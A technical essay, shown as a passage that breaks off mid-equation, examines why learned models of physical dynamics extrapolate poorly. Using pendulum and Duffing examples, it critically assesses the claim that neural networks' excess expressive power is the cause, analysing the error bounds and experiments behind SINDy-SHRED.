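# Why neural networks extrapolate poorly when learning physical dynamics, and whether excess expressive power is the cause

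## What it means to learn dynamics and to extrapolate

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes with time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a planet in orbit, or air rising over warm ground. The rule is called the system's dynamics, and physicists traditionally worked it out by hand. Researchers now also train neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, on recordings of a system's motion and use the trained network in place of the rule. These models often do well on motion that resembles the recordings and badly on other motion of the same system, for instance at a higher energy or with a changed setting of the apparatus. One explanation is that neural networks are too flexible, so many different functions fit the recordings and a good fit does not identify the true rule. Judging that explanation requires being clear about what a model learns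 and which predictions count as extrapolation.

### The pendulum, its vector field and its flow map

Two numbers give the state of a frictionless pendulum, the angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the angular velocity $\omega$. In units where gravity and the length of the rod drop out, its dynamics are

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -\sin\theta,$$

where the dot means rate of change. The right-hand sides together form the vector field $f$, the function that takes a state $x=(\theta,\omega)$ and returns its rate of change. The energy $E=\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\theta$ stays constant throughout the motion. Below $E=2$ the pendulum swings back and forth, and above it the pendulum goes over the top and keeps turning.

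A model can learn this vector field, or it can learn the flow map, which takes the current state to the state a fixed time $\Delta t$ later. Both can produce a rollout, a long prediction in which each predicted state becomes the next input. A flow map can be applied repeatedly, while a vector field needs a numerical solver to turn rates of change into steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, computes $x_{n+1}=x_n+\Delta t\,f(x_n)$. The more accurate fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates $f$ four times per step and averages the results.

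Every well-behaved vector field has a flow map, but not every map is the flow map of a vector field. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) gives the example $x\mapsto -x$ on a line. Trajectories on a line cannot cross, so a flow keeps points in order, whereas this map reverses them. The difference hardly matters for small time steps, but many learned simulators take large ones.

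A model can also predict well with a vector field that is not the system's true one. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, sampled a harmonic oscillator (the pendulum with $\sin\theta$ replaced by $\theta$) at intervals of 0.1 and fitted a linear vector field with four coefficients, which can represent the true law. When they trained it through Euler steps, it predicted well at a step of 0.1 and worse at other step sizes, including smaller ones. When they trained it through RK4 steps, the error fell as the step shrank and then levelled off. Euler's method slightly increases the oscillator's amplitude at each step, so the best-fitting field contains a spurious damping of about 0.05 to cancel the increase. When that field is integrated accurately, the oscillator loses about 27% of its amplitude every period. The model fits the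 data very well with the wrong law despite having only four parameters, so excess flexibility cannot be the cause of this failure.

### How different models represent dynamics

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the results. For the pendulum, the input is $(\theta,\omega)$, and the output is either the next state or the state's rate of change. The network keeps no memory between steps.

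A recurrent network keeps a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. This helps when the measurements leave out part of the physical state, such as the velocity. Ehrhardt, Monszpart and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Represent Mechanics via Long-term Extrapolation and Interpolation*, trained a recurrent network on images of a ball rolling in a bowl. The network set its hidden state from four frames, advanced it with a learned transition function, and predicted the ball's position at each step. Two popular variants, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory is kept. A GRU carries forward one list of numbers instead of the LSTM's two, which is part of why Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics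 and Koopman operators*, chose the GRU when they wanted a hidden state that obeys a simple differential equation.

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced neural ODEs, in which a network supplies the vector field and a solver integrates it. Training adjusts the weights until the integrated motion matches the data.

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), from *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015), uses no network at all. The user writes down a library of candidate terms, and a regression looks for the few that are needed:

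$$\dot X=\Theta(X)\,\Xi .$$

Here $\Theta(X)$ holds the value of every library term at every recorded state, and $\Xi$ holds the coefficients, most of which the method pushes to zero. With the library $1,\theta,\omega,\theta^2,\sin\theta,\cos\theta$, the correct pendulum model has two nonzero coefficients, 1 for $\omega$ in the first equation and $-1$ for $\sin\theta$ in the second.

These families of methods overlap in how they work. Gao and colleagues write one Euler step of SINDy as $z_{t+1}=z_t+\Theta(z_t)\,\Xi\,\Delta t$, which is a recurrent network whose update can only combine terms listed in its library. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that SINDy, too, fits the step size instead of the law when it estimates rates of change by crude differences between successive data points. The main difference between a library and a neural network is the range of functions each can represent.

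### Four kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolation is prediction outside the training range, meaning the region of states, parameters and times that the data cover. Different kinds of extrapolation require different things of a model.

Running a model for longer than the recordings is often the mildest. A frictionless pendulum at constant energy retraces the same closed curve of states for ever, so a model trained on two periods and run for two hundred needs no new part of the law. It needs the part it already has, very accurately. (A system that drifts is another matter, since late times then bring new states.)

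New starting states are harder when they lead to states missing from the training data. If a model is trained on pendulum swings of up to 30 degrees and the pendulum is then released at 170, the rollout passes through angles for which the model has seen no accelerations, so it has to fill in the missing stretch of the sine curve. New starts that lie among the old ones are closer to interpolation, even when authors call them extrapolation. The choice of coordinates also matters. *Symplectic ODE-Net* (2019) trained a pendulum model with some built-in mechanics on starting angles from $-\pi$ to $3\pi$. The learned functions went wrong beyond that range, although an angle of $4\pi$ is physically the same position as 0. The remedy was to feed the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which repeat every $2\pi$, so that no angle lies outside the training range.

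A system with friction may have several attractors, which are states or cycles in which motion can end. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. The usual test case is the Duffing oscillator, a damped mass whose restoring force contains a cubic term. The versions used here have two resting positions. Trajectories recorded in one basin never settle on the other basin's attractor. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, therefore treat each basin as a separate domain with its own long-term statistics. The problem is much easier with a single attractor, because one sufficiently long trajectory is enough to determine the dynamics on it.

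Finally, a control parameter $\mu$ may take a value outside the recorded ones. The vector field is then $f(x,\mu)$, and the model must capture how the law changes with $\mu$. In the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection, stronger heating turns steady motion into chaos. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) argues that reconstructing isolated systems is not enough for this kind of extrapolation and that a model has to capture a whole family of them. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) produced chaotic Lorenz motion at parameter values where it had not trained on any chaotic motion.

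So a longer rollout usually stays within the part of the law that the data cover, while new energies, other basins and new parameter values generally do not. These three also differ in difficulty. In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) trained a plain library and two hybrids of a library and a neural network on one basin of the Duffing oscillator. On their scale, always predicting zero would score an error of about 1. The models scored 0.48 to 0.56 on motion like the training data, 0.34 to 0.37 at shifted parameters, and 4.9 to 11.0 in the other basin. The other basin was clearly the hardest, but errors of about half the signal on familiar motion are already poor, so these figures are better for ranking the tasks than for measuring how hard each one is.

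### Wrong laws and growing errors

A rollout can go astray even though the learned law is nearly right. Let $E_n$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $n$ steps. Suppose the learned map errs by at most $\varepsilon$ in one step from a true state, and stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor $L$. Then

$$E_{n+1}\le L\,E_n+\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n\le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\quad(L\neq 1).$$

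*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) uses a recurrence of this kind to distinguish easy systems from hard ones. The error after $n$ steps is at most $n\varepsilon$ if $L\le1$, but the bound grows geometrically if $L>1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Any faithful model of a chaotic system has $L>1$, because nearby states separate at an average exponential rate $\lambda$, the leading Lyapunov exponent, and $L$ cannot be smaller than $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* estimates $\lambda$ at about 0.90 for the Lorenz system at its standard chaotic setting, and at 1.04 for its transformer's learned version of the system. At the Lorenz system's rate, cutting the one-step error a thousandfold extends an accurate forecast by only about 7.6 units of time.

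Theorems about one step do not automatically extend to long rollouts, because errors accumulate. *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bishop, 2022) distinguishes approximating the map from approximating the trajectory. Most earlier results on trajectories assume a finite time and a bounded region, so that a small enough one-step error keeps the total error within limits. Bishop's result covers unlimited time, but it requires the system to eventually contract differences between states on average, so that old errors shrink faster than new ones build up.

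A wrong law is a different fault. The one-step error is then large at some states, and it stays large however short the rollout. To detect it, one can take a state from the rollout and compare one step of the model with one step of the true system from that same state. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, did this for learned simulators of a chaotic two-dimensional fluid. With $F$ the true one-step map, $\hat F$ the learned one, and $x_k$ and $\hat x_k$ the true and predicted states, they split the error into

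$$\hat x_{k+1}-x_{k+1}=\underbrace{\hat F(\hat x_k)-F(\hat x_k)}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{F(\hat x_k)-F(x_k)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} .$$

The two parts can partly cancel, and the true dynamics can shrink old errors for a while, so a low total does not prove that the steps are accurate. One network had lower rollout error in almost every test case when it received a single past frame than when it received four, even though the single-frame version's one-step errors added up to more. Another network had the lowest total error over the first 100 steps, but some of its rollouts blew up after step 140, 50 of 256 in the worst case. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 had almost the same total error as the rest, but their one-step errors were consistently larger.

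In a chaotic system, even the exact equations fail a point-by-point comparison with the true trajectory if the starting state is off by a rounding error. Göring and colleagues therefore compare long-term behaviour. Their statistical measure is the distance between the fractions of time that the true and modelled motions spend in each part of state space. Their topological measure checks that the Lyapunov exponents agree in sign, that the largest is close in value, and that the two motions settle in nearly the same place. They compute both measures for each starting state before averaging. This matters because overall statistics can hide errors at individual starting states. Li and colleagues, for example, found models with the right overall frequency of extreme events that predicted far too many from some starting states and far too few from others.

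### Hypothesis class, expressive power and inductive bias

The hypothesis class of a model is the set of all functions it can compute with different values of its adjustable parameters. For SINDy with the six-term library above, the class consists of the weighted sums of those six terms. Expressive power is the size and variety of the hypothesis class. The number of parameters is a poor measure of expressive power because a network with a million weights but no activation functions can compute only linear functions plus a constant.

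A method's inductive bias is whatever determines which member of the class it selects when many fit the data equally well. This bias may come from the library, the architecture, the initial weights or the training procedure. Göring and colleagues call a library a strong prior. They say that recurrent networks have no explicit prior, but that initialisation and training may introduce an implicit one.

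The universal approximation theorem is the formal basis for calling neural networks expressive. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (2024) restates a version in which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) region to any desired accuracy, provided the layer is wide enough and the activation function is not a polynomial.

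The theorem applies only to a bounded region of inputs. van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that the result extends to all inputs, and gives $\sin x$, the pendulum's force law, as one of the counterexamples. If the activation function levels off at both ends, as tanh does, the output of a network with one input approaches a constant as the input moves far from zero in either direction. The sine keeps oscillating between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst error is at least 1 however many neurons the network has. An activation function tailored to the sine avoids this limit. Inside the bounded region, the theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but it doesn't show how to find one or constrain the network's values elsewhere. Two networks can therefore match the pendulum's acceleration to six decimal places at every angle up to 30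 degrees and disagree by any amount at 170 degrees.

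## The argument that networks have too much expressive power

Gao and colleagues argue that excessive expressive power is a critical reason why most neural networks fail to capture physics. Their 2025 paper presents this argument alongside two theorems and a series of experiments. It also introduces SINDy-SHRED, a method that trains a recurrent network's hidden state to follow an equation built from a library of candidate functions.

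### From training error to extrapolation

The argument starts from the standard theory of learning from samples. A function $f$ has a training error, which is its average loss on the $n$ recorded examples, and a true error, which is its expected loss on a new example from the same source:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,\big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\big].$$

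The loss $\ell$ might be the squared difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and the correct answer $y$. Training makes $\hat R$ small, but the user cares about $R$, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap. A very expressive class contains functions that fit the noise in the samples, so the gap tends to grow with expressive power. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks can extrapolate poorly even though they are universal approximators. In their view, SINDy avoids the problem because its hypothesis class is "moderately sized" and it models time as continuous.

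They illustrate this with a frictionless pendulum. They trained a GRU with three stacked layers of 500 units, or roughly 3.8 million weights, and it continued the motion much less accurately than SINDy did. They blame the network's "overly strong expressive power". According to Gao's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable machine learning and governing law discovery* (2026), the SINDy model chose from 12 candidate terms, including $\sin\theta$. So the two models differed in the size of their hypothesis classes, but SINDy also had the exact law available to it, and it predicted the rate of change while the GRU predicted the next value. Testing a narrower GRU, or SINDy without the sine term, would have helped to separate these explanations. The test was also only a longer run of the same motion, which brings no new states once the recording covers a full swing, so this GRU failed to stay accurate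 over a long rollout.

### The two error bounds

The library theorem assumes that the true vector field is exactly $\Theta(x)\,\xi^*$ for some coefficients $\xi^*$, and that least squares estimates those coefficients from $n$ noisy rates of change. The expected distance between the predicted and the true state after time $T$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x(T)-x(T)\|\le O\!\left(e^{LT}\,s\,\sqrt{\frac pn}\right).$$

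Here $p$ is the number of terms in the library and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the vector field $f$ is the largest ratio of the difference in $f$ between two states to the distance between those states, so one time step stretches distances by at most a factor of $e^{L\Delta t}$. $O$ omits constant factors.

The proof first bounds the error in the coefficients, which is at most about $s\sqrt{p/(cn)}$ because least squares averages out the noise. Here $c$ measures how easily the library's terms can be told apart using the data. The coefficient errors make the vector field slightly wrong, and the proof then uses Grönwall's inequality, a standard result, to limit how fast the resulting error can grow.

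The network theorem concerns a network with $k$ layers and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network predicts one step at a time and takes $H=T/\Delta t$ steps. Each layer's weight matrix has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x(T)-x(T)\|\le O\!\left((\log n)^4\,B^{k(H+1)}\sqrt{\frac kn}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

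The power of $B$ comes from a measure of expressive power called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs at the $n$ data points. This complexity is at most about $\sqrt k\,B^k/\sqrt n$ for a single pass through these networks. One pass can also stretch distances by up to $B^k$, and $H$ passes in a row by up to $B^{kH}$.

The bound is uninformative even in a small case. For $B=2$, three layers and ten steps, $B^{k(H+1)}=2^{33}$, about 8.6 billion. With a million samples, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 0.0017, so the product is about 15 million, and the factor $(\log n)^4$ would multiply that by another 36,000. But the proof confines predictions and correct values to the interval from $-1$ to $1$, so no error can exceed 2. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take around $2\times10^{20}$ samples, even without the logarithmic factor.

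Much of the bound's size comes from the method of proof. A 500-by-500 rotation matrix preserves every distance, yet its Frobenius norm is about 22, so the bound includes stretching that does not happen. The bound also depends on the number of steps, $H$. Filming the same motion at twice the frame rate doubles $H$ and roughly squares the factor, although the faster recording contains more information. Gao and colleagues consider this a real difficulty for networks that generate video.

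The library bound also becomes uninformative, but later. For the pendulum in the units used earlier, $L=1$ and a small swing lasts about $2\pi$. With 12 terms, a million samples, noise of 0.01 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is about 0.02 after one swing, 10 after two, and more than $10^{22}$ after ten. The actual error would grow roughly in proportion to time, because a slightly wrong coefficient on the sine mostly makes the period slightly wrong. Gao notes that the errors of SINDy models grow almost linearly over moderate times.

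The 2025 network theorem also mistakenly states its bound for the distance, although its proof bounds the squared distance. The journal version of *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2026) corrects this by squaring the distance in the theorem. In the example above, the correction lowers the guaranteed distance from 15 million to about 3,900, which is no more useful. The guaranteed distance then shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for networks and $n^{-1/2}$ for the library, and the journal version cites the networks' slower rate as a further disadvantage.

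### Why the bounds cannot rank the two methods

An upper bound on error limits how badly a method can do. Proving that networks must do worse than libraries would require a lower bound on the network's error, which neither theorem provides.

The theorems also measure the two hypothesis classes differently. The network bound uses Rademacher complexity, which the library proof never computes. The library's Rademacher complexity would be infinite, because the class allows coefficients of any size and larger coefficients match the random signs ever more strongly, so the library is not moderately sized by this measure. It gets a good bound because the proof assumes the right answer is in the class and only has to show how well least squares finds it. The network bound does not use the true system's $L$ and increases with the worst stretching that any network in the class could produce.

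One can treat both methods alike by using the continuous-time form of the earlier bound on rollout errors. If a fitted vector field, from either a library or a network, differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state the rollout visits, then

$$\|\hat x(T)-x(T)\|\le \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{LT}-1}{L}.$$

The methods differ only in $\varepsilon$, the error of the fitted law along the rollout. Neither the number of layers nor the size of the weights appears in the formula. The disagreement is therefore about how large $\varepsilon$ is outside the training range.

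### New samples and new states

The generalisation gap in the network theorem does not imply poor extrapolation, even if networks do extrapolate poorly, because the true error $R(f)$ is an average over the same distribution that produced the training data. Gao assumes that the data are independent pairs, each consisting of a starting state and the state $H$ steps later, and that all of them lie in one bounded region. Gao also assumes that every network in the class maps that region into itself and that the trained network reproduces all the recorded outcomes exactly. The theorem therefore does not cover higher energies or rollouts longer than the recorded ones. In the 2025 appendix, instead of assuming that networks map the region into itself, Gao and colleagues project each predicted state back into the input domain, and they acknowledge that there is "no clear assurance" of how a network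 behaves outside it.

Recording more swings of up to 30 degrees cannot give correct predictions at 170 degrees, because small swings do not determine the acceleration at large angles unless something else links the two. The generalisation gap therefore cannot be the cause of this failure, since in both bounds the error vanishes as $n$ grows. More data would improve the model's accuracy on small swings, and so its long rollouts at those energies. The argument from the gap has some force there, especially when recordings are short and noisy.

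The library theorem also applies outside the training range. Its bounded region must contain the true and predicted trajectories, but it need not be the region the data came from. A library fitted to small swings can therefore have a guarantee at 170 degrees. The guarantee depends on the assumption about $\xi^*$, which is that the measured rates of change equal $\Theta(X)\,\xi^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. This assumes that the library contains the true terms, so coefficients that are right for small swings are right everywhere.

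A small library does not prevent poor extrapolation if it lacks the true terms. For example, a library with only $\theta$ and $\theta^3$ can produce $\theta-\theta^3/6$, which matches $\sin\theta$ to within 0.0004 at all angles up to 30 degrees. At 170 degrees the pendulum's true acceleration is $-0.17$, but this model gives $+1.39$, which is in the wrong direction and eight times too strong. Adding unnecessary terms does much less harm. Going from 12 terms to 1,200 multiplies the library bound by only 10 if $c$ stays the same, and a hundred times more data would offset this increase.

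In practice $c$ may vary, because it depends on both the library and the range of the data. A library may contain both $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which are almost identical on small swings. For evenly spread angles, $c$ is then about 27,000 times smaller when the data stop at 30 degrees than when they cover the full circle, and the bound on the coefficient error is about 165 times larger. Narrow data therefore weaken the guarantee even when the library is correct.

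### How SINDy-SHRED ties a hidden state to an equation

In a shallow recurrent decoder (SHRED), a GRU reads the recent history of a few sensors, and a small feed-forward network, the decoder, reconstructs the whole image or physical field from the GRU's hidden state. Infinitely many hidden representations would allow equally good reconstructions, but most do not follow any simple equation. SINDy-SHRED searches for one that does.

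During training, the method obtains each hidden state in two ways. The GRU computes $z_t$ from the measurements, and a library equation computes $\tilde z_t$ by advancing the previous hidden state through several small Euler steps. The loss penalises any difference between the two:

$$\mathcal L=\big\|X_t-\hat X_t\big\|^2+\sum_b\big\|z_t-\tilde z_t^{(b)}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Xi\|_0 .$$

The first term compares the true frame $X_t$ with the decoder's reconstruction $\hat X_t$. The last term is the number of nonzero coefficients multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The sum over $b$ covers several versions of the equation, from one that keeps every term to one that keeps none. Training adjusts the GRU, the decoder and the coefficients together, so the hidden state and the equation gradually adapt to each other. At intervals, training also sets small coefficients to zero.

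Gao and colleagues give two reasons for doing this gradually. The hidden state of an ordinary SHRED model follows no library equation, so fitting one after training is unlikely to work. Replacing the GRU with an equation from the start could lose information that the decoder needs. After training, a short stretch of measurements supplies a starting value of $z$, the equation alone carries it forward, and the decoder turns the result into images.

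SINDy-SHRED uses an expressive network to find coordinates and restricts only the law of motion. Even that restriction is looser than the argument about expressive power suggests. Gao and colleagues themselves call the expressive power of library functions "surprisingly strong" and point out that polynomials can approximate any differentiable function through Taylor's theorem.

### The pendulum video

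The main comparison with other networks uses a 14-second video of a rod swinging on a nail, which Gao and colleagues reduced to 390 frames of 24 by 27 pixels. SINDy-SHRED used 100 pixels as sensors and had a single hidden variable. The 2025 paper compares it with four image-prediction networks: ResNet and SimVP, built from convolutions (filters that slide over the image), and ConvLSTM and PredRNN, which combine convolutions with recurrent memory. In 2026 Gao and colleagues added plain SHRED, a linear SINDy model that works directly on the pixels, and SINDy-AE. SINDy-AE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and models those numbers with a library equation. The errors below are mean squared errors.

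| Model | Parameters | Training time | Frames 0–100 | Frames 100–200 | Frames 200–275 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy-SHRED | 44K | 17 min | 0.0170 | 0.0094 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
| PredRNN | 444K | 178 min | 0.0102 | 0.0179 | 0.0169 | 0.0148 |
| ConvLSTM | 260K | 100 min | 0.0092 | 0.0186 | 0.0199 | 0.0155 |
| SINDy-AE | 200K | 6 min | 0.0169 | 0.0151 | 0.0152 | 0.0158 |
| SHRED | 240K | 8 min | 0.0124 | 0.0208 | 0.0283 | 0.0166 |
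| ResNet | 2.7M | 24 min | 0.0208 | 0.0188 | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |
| SimVP | 460K | 30 min | 0.0229 | 0.0247 | 0.0283 | 0.0253 |
| SINDy (linear) | 420K | 8 min | 0.0404 | 0.0420 | 0.0421 | 0.0414 |

(The printed total for plain SHRED is the average of its first two windows. All 275 frames give about 0.0198.)

SINDy-SHRED has the lowest total error and a large lead in the late frames. Over the first 100 frames, however, ConvLSTM, PredRNN and plain SHRED all do better, and SINDy-AE does slightly better.

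The table gives little evidence that expressive power causes the error. Among the four original baselines, ResNet has almost six times as many parameters as SimVP and a lower error, and PredRNN has more parameters than ConvLSTM and a slightly lower error. Parameter counts are a poor measure of expressive power, but the linear SINDy model is a clearer case. It has 420,000 parameters, one for each ordered pair of the 648 pixels, but can represent only linear dynamics. Its law of motion is the most restricted in the table, and its error is the largest in every window. Gao and colleagues also tried SINDy-SHRED with a purely linear library, which they call Koopman-SHRED. It struggled with the details of the pendulum video, and they suspect that the linear restriction oversimplified the dynamics.

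The comparison between SHRED and SINDy-SHRED is more favourable to their case. In the last window, SINDy-SHRED, which includes a library equation, has less than a fifth of the error of plain SHRED, which does not. But plain SHRED also has more than five times as many parameters, and it is a sensing method that cannot forecast by itself. To make it forecast, Gao describes training a second GRU to predict the sensor readings, which SHRED then converts into images. Gao ran this version on sea-surface temperatures, and SINDy-SHRED forecast much better over about 500 weeks. This is good evidence that a short equation can be more stable than a GRU over a long rollout, but it does not isolate the effect of how many functions each can represent.

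It is also unclear how relevant the pendulum test is to extrapolation. The 2025 appendix describes all 390 frames as training data and mentions no held-out frames. Every frame comes from a single run of one pendulum, so the test involves no new starting energy. The baselines received 20 frames of history, about a third of a full swing, while SINDy-SHRED received 60, about one full swing.

Friction shrinks the swings over time, so later frames might be easier to predict. SINDy-SHRED's error does fall by more than two-thirds from the first window to the last, which is unusual for a rollout. PredRNN provides a check because after frame 120 it produces only the average frame of the whole video, so its late error is that of a still picture. That error barely changes, from 0.0179 in the middle window (where PredRNN's output was still for 80 of the 100 frames) to 0.0169 in the last. Friction may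 explain part of SINDy-SHRED's improvement, since timing errors add less pixel error when the swings are small, but it does not explain why SINDy-SHRED's error is less than a third of the still picture's. ConvLSTM, ResNet and SimVP all had larger errors than the still picture in the last window, which can easily happen when a model predicts swings that are out of step with the real ones.

The equation that SINDy-SHRED found for the rod is

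$$\ddot z=-10.87\sin z+0.48\sin\dot z-0.06\,\dot z^3+0.17\,\dot z^2 .$$

Gao and colleagues interpret the terms in $\dot z$ as complex damping. Near rest, however, $\sin\dot z$ is almost equal to $\dot z$, and its positive coefficient adds energy. If the printed signs are right, small swings double in size about every one and a half swings until the cubic term stops the growth, so the model's rod, unlike the real one, never comes to rest. A 14-second video may show little of the rod moving slowly, so an equation can fit the video well and still be wrong at low speeds. The library equation thus has the same kind of fault that the argument attributes to networks.

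The sea-surface data provide a real test of forecasting. The example code on the University of Washington's project page for SINDy-SHRED trains on the first 1,000 weekly samples, validates on the next 30 and tests on the rest. Gao and colleagues report a typical error of about 0.75 °C over 318 test weeks, using three linear equations. However, the system is strongly seasonal and mostly returns to familiar states. The equations also contain a warming component that doubles about every 45 years, which fits a 27-year record but cannot continue for centuries.

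### The case for a restricted class without the bounds

Other researchers give related diagnoses. Miñoza (2026), in *SPIKE*, argues that physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy a known differential equation, overfit inside the training domain and generalise poorly beyond it. Miñoza's remedy is again a simple law for a set of learned variables, in this case a linear one. Machado and Jones (2023) write that many current methods produce models that fail outside the training set and violate basic physical laws. They propose adding known physical facts to SINDy, so they evidently do not think a library is sufficient by itself. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, claim more mildly that networks typically need large data sets while SINDy can recover equations from fairly small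 ones. *Data-driven recurrent models to forecast and control high-dimensional dynamical systems*, a dissertation from the same university as SINDy-SHRED, treats expressive power as an advantage. It says recurrent networks represent nonlinear physics more expressively than linear methods and need far less data than transformers.

A remark by Gao and colleagues about "local perturbations" suggests a better argument for SINDy-SHRED than the two theorems do. In a very flexible model, each data point mainly constrains the function nearby, so noise can distort the function in one place without affecting it elsewhere. During a rollout, a small error moves the predicted state slightly off the recorded curve, where the data do not constrain the function, so the next error may be larger and the rollout can drift further. In a library with a few coefficients, every data point helps determine every coefficient,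 so noise averages out over the whole recording and the data also constrain the function off the curve. SINDy-SHRED also depends less on having the right terms in the library, because the GRU can search for coordinates in which a short equation works.

This argument is plausible and fits SINDy-SHRED's good late frames in the pendulum video. But it depends on how a class of functions links a model's values at states far apart, and a class with few functions can link them wrongly. For example, the polynomial $\theta-\theta^3/6$ links small angles to large ones as rigidly as the sine does, but it is inaccurate at large angles. According to the 2025 appendix, an equation greatly helps long-term extrapolation when the library can closely describe the system.

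## What the data leave undecided, and when a list of terms decides it

Whether a fitted law extrapolates depends on both the data and the laws the model could choose from. For example, in the units used earlier, a pendulum at angle $x$ has acceleration $-\sin x$, and two other force laws are almost identical to it at small angles.

| Angle $x$ | $-x$ | $-\sin x$ | $-(x-x^3/6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
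| 0.1 | −0.1000 | −0.0998 | −0.0998 |
| 0.2 | −0.2000 | −0.1987 | −0.1987 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −2.00 | −0.91 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.14 | +1.50 |

Up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the sine, straight-line and cubic laws differ by at most about 0.0013. At 3 radians, where the pendulum is almost upright, the straight line predicts an acceleration twenty times too large, and the cubic predicts one in the wrong direction. If each measured acceleration has noise of 0.01, it takes roughly 10,000 measurements below 0.2 radians to tell the sine from the best-fitting straight line, and roughly 600 million to tell it from the cubic.

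Consider two models, $-c\,x$ and $-c\sin x$, each with one adjustable coefficient. Both fit small swings well, with $c\approx0.996$ for the first and $c\approx1$ for the second, but at 3 radians they predict $-2.99$ and $-0.14$. The two hypothesis classes are equally small, so size can't explain why only the second extrapolates. In a class this small, fitting $c$ to the data also fixes the predictions at large angles, but those predictions are right only if the class contains the true law.

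### Strict learnability

Göring and colleagues made this idea precise for systems with several basins of attraction, where the data come from some basins and the test is on the others. Let $\mathcal H$ be the hypothesis class, and let $\mathcal H_0$ be all the models in it that reproduce the long-term behaviour in the recorded basins perfectly. The problem is strictly learnable if every one of these models is also perfect in the unrecorded basins:

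$$\mathcal E^{\text{test}}(\Phi)=0\quad\text{for all }\Phi\in\mathcal H_0 .$$

Göring and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one model that is right everywhere, which excludes $-c\,x$ as a model of the pendulum. The definition leaves out the training procedure. It also assumes a perfect fit, and with perfect data the sine and the cubic can be told apart even on small swings, so noise needs separate treatment.

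A single bad model can make a class fail this test, so Göring and colleagues also define a graded version. It uses the distribution of errors on the other basins for a parameter setting chosen at random from all those that are perfect on the recorded basins. Strict learnability means that the whole distribution is at zero. A class in which one such setting in a billion gets the other basins wrong would fail the strict test but still be quite safe in practice.

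### How one trajectory can fix a library model

Göring and colleagues proved that if the true vector field is a weighted sum of the library's terms $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_m$, a single trajectory is usually enough to make the problem strictly learnable.

The proof takes a library model that is perfect in the recorded basin. By their statistical measure, this model's motion spends the same share of time in every region as the true motion does, and this holds for every duration $T$. Comparing one duration with a slightly longer one reveals where the motion is at time $T$, so the two trajectories must coincide. Along that trajectory the model and the true system therefore have the same rate of change. With $\theta_i$ for the model's coefficients and $\theta_i^*$ for the true ones in any one of the equations,

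$$\sum_{i=1}^m(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)\,\psi_i(x(t))=0\quad\text{for all } t .$$

If the terms are linearly independent as functions on the trajectory, then the data determine every coefficient, so $\theta_i=\theta_i^*$ for every $i$. The coefficients are the same everywhere in state space, so the data also determine the law in basins with no recorded data.

The exception is a trajectory along which some linear combination of library terms, with coefficients not all zero, vanishes. Göring and colleagues describe such a trajectory as solving an algebraic equation in the library terms. The simplest case is a harmonic oscillator moving on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$. If the library contains all polynomials in $x$ and $y$ up to degree three, three independent combinations vanish on the circle, namely $x^2+y^2-1$ and its products with $x$ and $y$. Before trusting a model, a user can check for this by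 forming the matrix with entries $\sum_k\psi_i(x_k)\psi_j(x_k)$, summed over all data points $x_k$, and looking for a nonzero vector that the matrix sends to zero.

Systems that conserve energy are prone to this problem, because every trajectory satisfies an equation if the library contains the terms that make up the energy. Take the six-term pendulum library from earlier ($1,\theta,\omega,\theta^2,\sin\theta,\cos\theta$) and add $\omega^2$. In a recording at energy $E_0$, the expression $\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\theta-E_0$ is always zero, so the law

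$$\dot\omega=-\sin\theta+k\left(\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\theta-E_0\right)$$

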